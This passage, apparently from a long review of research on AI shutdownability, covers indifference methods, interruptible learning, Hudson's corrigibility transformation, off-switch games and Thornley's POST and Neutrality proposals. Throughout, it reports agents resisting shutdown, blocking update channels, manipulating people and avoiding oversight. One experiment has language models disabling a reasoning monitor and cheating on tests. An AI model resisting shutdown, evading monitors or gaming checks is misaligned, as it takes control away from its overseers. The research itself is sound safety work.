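Carey and Everitt describe an improved method, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor discussed in 2016. The agent imagines one world in which a shutdown request arrives and another in which it doesn't, and chooses the plan with the best combined result. It ignores any effect its actions have on whether the request arrives. If the two worlds have equal weight, safe software for the construction machinery scores 99 + 10 = 109 and dangerous software scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent therefore prepares for shutdown without trying to influence the request.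 How much it will give up to prepare depends on the weights, which the designer has to choose.

Both methods fail in Carey and Everitt's counterexample, where an agent can manipulate a person who is equally likely to want it on or off. Manipulation brings the agent some extra reward, but sometimes stops the person from requesting a shutdown they want. An indifferent agent obeys every request, but still manipulates the person for the extra reward. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down. Indifference only removes the agent's motive to influence whether the button is pressed, so the agent can still have other reasons to manipulate people.

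Carey and Everitt also propose imposing their three properties on the agent as strict constraints. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error raises another problem, because interruptions become part of the experience it learns from. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choice of action, and ask whether repeated interruptions change what the agent eventually learns to do.

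The answer depends on how the agent updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard methods move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- SARSA: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a robot earns 6 for sorting parcels indoors or 10 for collecting parcels from across a courtyard. To cross the courtyard, it must first open a door, where half the time somebody sends it back and it earns nothing. With γ equal to 1, SARSA assigns opening the door a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is less than 6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

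Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to opening the door, because crossing is the best action from there even when somebody prevents it. In the long run, the robot behaves as if the interruptions had never happened, provided they leave it enough chances to try each action. Orseau and Armstrong show that SARSA gains the same property with a small change, in which the agent updates its estimate with the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

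*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of learning. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) adds that the agent's model of the world must leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that knows which cable carries the shutdown signal and could cut it.

### The corrigibility transformation

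Hudson's own method also makes an agent plan as if nobody will correct it, but it works by changing how the agent earns reward. It applies to any update of the agent's goal, including shutdown, that people send through a designated channel. It has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
2. For each action, estimate how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action and refused updates.
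3. Reward the agent with this estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses updates or accepts them. Add a small bonus if it accepts.
4. Make the agent care only about this immediate reward, so that it gains nothing by keeping its goal for later.

Hudson illustrates the method with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. The agent could first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the choices have the following values and the bonus is 1.

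| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 4 | 11 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

Under its original goal, the agent does best by going directly and refusing. If the designer only forbids refusal, the agent makes the detour, which is worth 8, because going directly and accepting is worth only 4. After the transformation, the agent goes directly and accepts.

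Hudson proves that, until the first request arrives, the transformed agent performs as well on the original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to which goal the agent has, and that the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has.

Hudson trained small neural networks on a version of this task in which the tile produced a shutdown request 90% of the time. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs. No other method, including a large reward for shutting down, reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse never shut down through the designated channel, and in 63% of runs they pressed the button that blocked requests from that channel.

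In a second task, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit triggered an update. Agents that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided the supervised fruit. The transformed agents accepted updates in 98% of trials when fruit was plentiful and 95% when it was scarce. Agents given a large reward for updates accepted them in 96% of trials when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce.

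Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing without being caught, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time on average, compared with 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in 92% of cases. Hudson intended this, because the method makes an agent accept correction but doesn't improve its original goal.

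The language model result is weaker evidence than the other two. The models were prompted to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that followed this instruction would produce the same result whatever its incentives. Hudson suggests that applying the transformation in training would probably make models learn it more robustly, but the experiment didn't test this.

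The transformation shares some of the weaknesses of utility indifference. Because the agent values its actions as if it will refuse every update, it has no reason to prepare for a safe shutdown unless its original goal provides one. Hudson's extension for successors penalises any action that creates an agent without the same properties, but someone has to specify which actions those are. The agent must also lose at least some utility by interfering with the update channel, or it may be indifferent between interfering and leaving the channel alone.

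Hudson also acknowledges that an agent may block updates as a side effect of acting for another reason. For example, the transformed agent may still shut down a server to save electricity, even if doing so cuts off the update channel.

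## Does uncertainty about what people want make an agent defer to them?

Uncertainty about what people want gives an agent a reason to defer to them, but only while it expects their decisions to be better than its own. If the agent is trying to satisfy people's preferences but is unsure what they are, it can treat someone pressing its off switch as evidence that its plan was bad, whereas an agent made indifferent to the switch doesn't care whether anybody presses it.

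This approach grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives three principles for them: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

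### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this idea to a robot that is considering an action. The action would give a person some utility U, which may be positive or negative. The person knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
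- Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person can approve it, which yields U, or press the off switch, which yields 0.

The robot is trying to maximise the person's utility. A rational person approves the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so deferring yields whichever is greater, U or 0. Before the person answers, the robot expects E[max(U, 0)] from deferring, E[U] from acting and 0 from switching itself off. Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

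E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields an expected 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers, and it would give up to 4 units of utility to keep its off switch working.

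This works only if the person's choice depends on U. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off while it waited, waiting would yield only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would act at once. The robot must also care about the person's utility, which an agent that cares only about paperclips does not. Thorstad's argument about shutdown requests relies on the same two conditions.

### People who make mistakes

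If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4, so the robot stops deferring. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a rational person | Error rate above which the robot acts |
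|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers only if it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* cites a related result by Smitha Milli and colleagues: when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

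Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the person's choices depend more closely on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Designers could increase the first term by making the robot more uncertain, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is worse at choosing what to propose, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

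Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Deferring yields

(chance that the action is good) × (chance that the person approves a good action) × (average gain) − (chance that it is bad) × (chance that the person approves a bad action) × (average loss).

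Unnecessary vetoes and careless approvals therefore affect the robot differently. In the first example, a person who never approves a bad action but vetoes more than two thirds of the good ones gives the robot a reason to bypass them. A person who approves everything gives it no such reason, because deferring to them yields 2, the same as acting. This is a safety concern because an overseer guarding against disasters may have good reason to veto many harmless actions.

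### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the version that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent has to choose an action, but can first learn the answer to some question at no cost. If it learns the answer, it can choose the best action in light of that answer. Good proved that

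the sum, over all answers, of (probability of the answer) × (best expected utility given that answer)

is never less than the best expected utility without learning. After any answer, the agent could still take the action it would have taken anyway, so it expects the information to improve its choice or make no difference.

Neth first objects that an agent may not meet the conditions of this theorem. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Some alternative decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows such a theory may prefer not to ask, because true answers can sometimes point to the wrong conclusion. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in the same way.

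Even an agent that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will update correctly, because exact conditionalisation takes too much computation in complex problems and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that an agent that gives any nonzero probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations.

The other objection is that the person's answer may not reveal their preferences. Neth adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking yields 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she has a 0.9 chance of approving and an average utility of 45 when she does, so deferring yields 40.5. Now suppose there is a probability ε that her answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her or because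 she is lying or deceiving herself. Deferring yields

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 if ε is greater than about 1.2%.

Good's theorem still applies to Rob, who loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer. But deferring also means obeying her answer, and if ε is 2%, Rob can listen to Alice and then book the hotel whatever she says.

If Rob's beliefs are accurate, this does Alice no harm on average, but it can hurt her if Rob is confident and wrong. Suppose her utility is in fact equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking is then worth 10 to her on average and deferring about 17.5, but Rob still books without asking. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. Neth concludes that it doesn't, because whether Rob defers depends on its prior (the beliefs it starts with). Specifying a good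 prior is presumably just as hard.

Neth accepts that robots might still defer in most cases, but a single failure could be irreversible, for example if a robot carried out a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange. Neth also sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be safe, because strong assumptions may not hold for real agents and weak ones don't prove much.

### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

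The original game has one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it stays on because the other might be good and it has 99 rounds left to find out.

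Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person say "wait", which rejects a proposal without shutting the robot down. If the person still chooses shutdown, the robot can infer that neither action is worth taking. But over many rounds, the robot may propose long plans that people find hard to evaluate. People then make more mistakes, which gives the robot more reason to ignore their choices.

The robot could ask about one simple step at a time, but this takes up people's time. In the first example, asking is worth 4 units of utility, so the robot won't ask if the time it takes is worth more than that. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it won't ask if the time is worth more than 0.1 units. Some restraint is desirable, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

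Freedman and Gleave found that the robots in their examples tended to fail in fairly safe ways. A robot that refused to shut down usually paused or looked for more information, and was unlikely to carry out the plan the person had just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### When the agent knows things that people don't

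In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that even an assistant that shares a rational person's goals may then do better by sometimes avoiding oversight.

In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant's code is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it yields 0.

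| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 and approves. The overall expected payoff is 1.

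They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. Whenever the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, and approves only if the computer runs version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do without talking to each other.

If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, they could approve exactly the two combinations that work. The assistant could then always defer, and the expected payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if an assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is among its best policies.

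Partial improvements in what the person knows, or in how much the assistant can tell them, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant stops asking about one of its two types of code. In other games, allowing the assistant one extra message also makes it defer less. This matters for advanced assistants, which might know far more than they could explain to anyone.

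These policies give the person the highest expected payoff, so avoiding oversight isn't obviously bad. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds on this game with a design that ranks deference above the agent's task.

### An agent with the wrong model

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants but has ruled out the truth. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

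A robot with this error takes the risky action even if the person tells it to shut down, because both of the values it considers possible are greater than 0. There is a 5% chance that the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the person's expected utility. The other cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person would be better off without the robot.

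Carey then adds a hard-coded override that forces the robot to obey a shutdown command. The person can now expect a utility of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But if a faulty robot can find a way to reach its goal while avoiding the override, it will do so. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, and some way to ensure that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid it. The aim is for shutdown to work even if the robot's prior or reward function contains serious mistakes.

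### Fully updated deference

An agent that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to defer to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this can make an agent resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

Suppose an agent thinks that people want one of three things. It starts working on the first, then sees its programmers moving towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first was wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Its options might have these expected utilities:

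- Guess which of the two people want, and pursue it: 50.
- Shut down and let people pursue what they want themselves: 70.
- Avoid shutdown, find out what people want, and then pursue it: 95.

The off-switch game compares shutting down with guessing, and shutting down is better. Staying on to learn more is better than either, but the original game lacks that option because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide.

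This would do little harm if the agent ended up with the right goal. But if its prior rules out what people want, more evidence won't correct the mistake. The agent will settle on the wrong goal and behave as if it had been given that goal from the start. It will also resist any attempt to change how it learns, because a different method would lead it to a different goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The agent has some reason to listen to people while it doesn't know the colour, but no reason once they tell it that the colour is red.

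Designers might try to make the agent believe that it can't learn any more about what people want. Arbital argues that this conflicts with the agent's reason for deferring, which is that it thinks people will pursue the right goal if it shuts down. If they will, the agent can learn about the goal by watching them. If the agent instead thinks that no evidence could settle what people want, it will maximise the average of the utility functions it still considers possible.

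### Replies to the problem

Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange on this argument between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thinks the argument misunderstands the proposal, because an agent could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that the prior needn't be perfect. If it includes a utility function close enough to the true one that maximising it gives people 99.9% of the possible utility, they would probably still be much better off than without the agent.

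Russell also questions whether an agent can get around the off-switch game by staying on to learn. Staying on is itself an action, and the agent can ask permission for it. Staying on is not a concern if it is certain to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance because the agent is using scarce resources, the agent has a reason to let people decide.

Yudkowsky replies that an agent can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, as soon as it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of collecting it. He also thinks that any rule people can currently state for learning human values would lead an agent far from those values. An agent with a perfect rule wouldn't need correcting, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

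Russell compares writing a rule for how an agent should learn people's values to writing down a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing the method is much easier than working out the answer in one's head, so he argues that specifying how to learn the values is progress over specifying the values themselves. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress towards an agent with the right goal, but he doesn't think it is progress towards one that people can shut down.

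According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether an agent could end up with a model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell gives reasons in his replies to think a carefully designed agent would seldom end up with such a model. But people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about. A prior that rules out the truth is one such mistake, and uncertainty alone provides no safeguard against it.

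### Training assistants at scale

Another objection was that nobody knew how to build assistance games into systems trained by deep learning. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals.

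A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead extended AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward for its own actions, then uses those predictions to plan ahead.

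They tested the assistant with a simulated person on houses that it hadn't seen in training. Working alone, the simulated person completed 71% of each house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the person placed or broke only 158 blocks. Real players also took fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

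The assistant learned to respond to corrections without being specifically trained to. When it built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. Systems trained on human ratings can earn a high score by fooling their raters, but in an assistance game the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so fooling the person doesn't help.

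These results show that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals is practical to train, at least in a simulated world that its designers fully understand. The experiment didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong, because the houses for training and testing came from the same collection. The assistant also had no off switch, so the experiment didn't show whether it would have left one working after inferring what the player was building.

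## Can an agent lack any preference about when it is shut down?

An agent can lack such a preference if its preferences are incomplete, and Thornley proposes training agents to be like this. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

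Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips satisfies POST. It always chooses a two-timestep life with 9 paperclips over a two-timestep life with 5. It chooses at random between either of those lives and a three-timestep life, however many paperclips the longer life contains. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, this agent doesn't have to care what people want.

### A gap that no improvement closes

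Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with ice cream. He chooses at random between pistachio and plain mint, and between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but he always chooses mint chocolate chip over plain mint. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, and the two kinds of mint would need different utilities.

This gap has limits, since Thornley would choose the pistachio every time if the shop put raisins in the mint. But a POST-agent never prefers one life to another of a different length, no matter how much better or worse one of them becomes. Thornley sees no reason to think that gaps have a maximum size.

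His Second and Third Theorems assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to a POST-agent. With complete preferences, the fact-finding agent could be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs that match a short life with a long one. A POST-agent lacks a preference in all 36 and can still prefer more facts to fewer between lives of equal length. The First Theorem covers agents with incomplete preferences, but only if they have a preference about the button, and a POST-agent has no preference between a life that ends now and one that continues.

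### From lives to lotteries

Real agents choose between lotteries, so POST needs an extension. Two lotteries are same-length if they give some probability to exactly the same lengths, even if those probabilities differ greatly. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. Trainers could aim for this directly, but he also derives it from POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet:

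- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a circle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has a preference between any two lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it also prefers X to Y whenever X is very likely to turn out better and never turns out worse.

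When two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other. By Negative Dominance, it has no preference between the lotteries either.

Partial overlap is harder to analyze. In the table, an agent earns money for its user, and the world is equally likely to be in any of three states. Each cell gives the amount earned and the length of the agent's life.

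| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each option beats the one below it in two of the three states. In the remaining state, the lives have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. F beats A in the same way. If a two-thirds chance counts as very likely, an agent with any preference between partly overlapping lotteries must prefer A to B, B to C, and so on back to A. This cycle violates acyclicity, so the agent can't have such preferences. Larger tables give the same result when "very likely" requires a higher probability.

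The agent therefore has no preference between A and B, even though A earns more in two states and B is never preferable. Anyone who thinks a sensible agent must prefer A could take the argument as a reason to reject POST. Thornley expects this oddity to have little practical effect, because he thinks competent agents will never face a choice between partly overlapping lotteries.

### Why the agent doesn't resist at random

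Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between short and long lives without choosing at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Allowing and resisting are same-length lotteries, meaning that they give a nonzero chance to the same lifespans, and POST lets an agent have preferences between such lotteries. For example, resisting might give a 1% chance of shutdown at the next timestep and allowing a 99% chance, but neither chance is zero.

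A competent agent never gives exactly zero probability to any length of its life, because it has to be able to learn. If it revises its beliefs by conditionalisation, no observation can raise a probability from zero. An agent that gave zero probability to some length might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if its life had that length and gain nothing otherwise.

### Neutrality

To find out which option the agent prefers, Thornley adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. He imagines a shop that gives each customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. For a dollar, the server will secretly make one flavour more likely. A customer who has no preference between the flavours will keep the dollar. In general, an agent with no preference between the possible results of a lottery won't make any of those results worse just to change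 their probabilities.

Thornley also expects training to instil this condition. A user won't mind if a coffee-fetching robot chooses at random between two identical cups. But if the robot bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it wastes the user's money, so trainers will reward it less.

The next step is to divide a lottery by length, with one part for shutdown after one timestep, another for shutdown after two, and so on. The agent has no preference between these parts because they have different lengths. It therefore won't accept a worse version of any part to shift probability between lengths, a result Thornley calls Neutrality. More precisely, if lotteries X and Y are same-length, and X is at least as good as Y at every possible length and better at one or more, the agent always chooses X.

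In 2024, Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance and proposed training agents to satisfy both it and POST. The later paper, last revised in July 2026, derives Neutrality from POST and the other conditions.

The paperclip agent shows what Neutrality does. People want to shut it down, and resisting would cost it one paperclip at the first timestep.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
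|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown after one timestep | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in that case | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of shutdown after two timesteps | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips in that case | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips overall | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short life and 3 instead of 2 in the long one, so it always allows shutdown.

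Two more conditions extend this result to other situations. Maximality requires the agent never to choose an option if it prefers another available one, and to choose at random among the remaining options. Resisting Shutdown is Costly holds if, for every way of resisting, there is some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals. The agent has the same reason not to cause its own shutdown.

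Resisting shutdown must have some downside for the agent, even a tiny one. Otherwise, neither resisting nor complying would be better for any given shutdown time, and the agent might resist at random. The agent also must not value resistance for its own sake.

### Is the agent reasoning badly?

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. The argument overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores the effect of its choices on how long it runs.

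Thornley answers a similar objection with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect their parked car. Whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, the driver would rather have kept the $10. The driver should still pay, because paying makes damage less likely and they would rather lose $10 than have the windscreen smashed. The paperclip agent has no corresponding preference for ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ over ⟨1, shutdown⟩, because these lives have different lengths.

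This reply shows that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. People may still want it to have different standards, since they often benefit when an agent keeps working. The benefits they lose when it stops are part of the safety tax.

### Neutrality+ and long-term plans

An agent that satisfies Neutrality can still give up earnings now for larger earnings later. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and has two options. Exploit earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second. Invest earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 1% chance of shutdown before the second timestep. Exploit is better if that shutdown happens and Invest is better if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

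Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each possible length, the agent works out the expected utility of an option given that length. It then adds up these expected utilities and chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is. If every dollar counts equally, the totals are

Exploit: 1 + (1 + 0) = 2 and

Invest: 0 + (0 + 3) = 3.

The agent chooses Invest.

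Adding these numbers makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same at every length. Thornley sets the scales with a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two lotteries:

- Early: an equal chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩.
- Late: an equal chance of ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩.

If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, it values an extra dollar equally in the short life and the long one. Trainers need an exact tie here rather than a gap, so they also train the agent to choose whichever of the two they improve slightly.

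The derivation of Neutrality+ assumes that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when it compares lotteries of a single length. It also assumes transitivity, and that swapping part of a lottery for something equally good makes no difference to the agent, provided that the chance of each length stays the same. The example shows how the proof works:

1. Invest gives 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to a lottery that gives 0 and 2.5.
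2. Because the scales match, the agent doesn't mind moving 1.25 from the long life to the short one. It is therefore indifferent between the lottery with 0 and 2.5 and another with 1.25 in each life.
3. Exploit gives only 1 in each life, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the lottery with 1.25 in each.
4. By transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

The same method works whenever one option has a higher total than another.

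An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It can still have accurate beliefs about its effect on that chance, but it ignores the effect when it makes decisions. An agent with utility indifference behaves as if it will never be shut down, so it invests even when shutdown will almost certainly come before the investment pays off. Designers can make a neutral agent more cautious by adjusting the scales it uses to value outcomes in lives of different lengths. For example, if they make a dollar count half as much in lives of one length, the agent acts as if that length were half as likely.

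Neutral agents can also protect themselves from damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot knows that it will receive the signal after four timesteps. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of earning 4 units of utility and a 50% chance of earning none, for an average of 2. If it waits one timestep for the road to clear, it is sure to earn 3. The robot waits because shutdown comes at the same time either way and waiting has the higher average utility.

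Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences between same-length lotteries, and Thornley expects it to face only such choices once people are using it. The gaps in its preferences therefore matter mainly in training, where the agent learns to choose at random between lives of different lengths. Because of these gaps, it later ignores the probability of each length.

### Unlikely futures count in full

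Ignoring these probabilities can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Working leads to shutdown at the next timestep with a probability of 1%, and stealing with a probability of 99%. If the agent survives, it earns a further $100. The expected earnings are

Work: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = $100 and

Steal: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = $3.

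A neutral agent steals, because $2 is more than $1 and $102 is more than $101.

Thornley argues that an agent has to be reckless in this sense to be shutdownable. Suppose the agent can instead earn $2 by concentrating on its task, which will probably lead to shutdown, or $1 while disabling its off switch, with the same amounts and probabilities as before. If the agent cares only about money, it has to treat the two cases alike, so an agent that would work to avoid shutdown would also disable its switch. The remedy is to make the agent care about something besides money. Since it will let people shut it down, they can retrain it to dislike stealing. This works only if people can tolerate the damage done before shutdown.

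Hudson objects that Thornley's approach treats a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, which can harm performance and falls short of corrigibility. In the investment example, the totals for Invest and Exploit remain 3 and 2 even if the chance of reaching the second timestep falls from 99% to one in a million. An agent that has just received a shutdown command would therefore still invest, although taking the dollar would almost certainly be better for its user. Designers could give less weight to unlikely lengths, but they have to set the weights before they know when the command will come.

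A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post raised a related concern that the agent's choices may depend on what it expects to happen if people see it do something outrageous and leave it running anyway. Such situations are so strange that it's hard to predict what an agent would believe about them, or to train it to think about them sensibly. Under Neutrality, the agent still won't give anything up to make these futures more likely. But it may resist shutdown if doing so seems to make one of them much better.

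### When survival is good news

This happens in a case that Thornley calls Evidence of Power. The paperclip agent has the same two options, but if it resists and is still running afterwards, it takes this as a sign that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips in the long life instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is better in the short life (1 paperclip rather than 0), but resisting is better in the long life (10 rather than 3).

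Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, but Neutrality+ does. If paperclips in the short and long lives have equal weight, the agent resists, because resisting totals 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing totals 1 + 3 = 4. To reverse the choice, designers would have to give a paperclip in the short life more than seven times as much weight as one in the long life.

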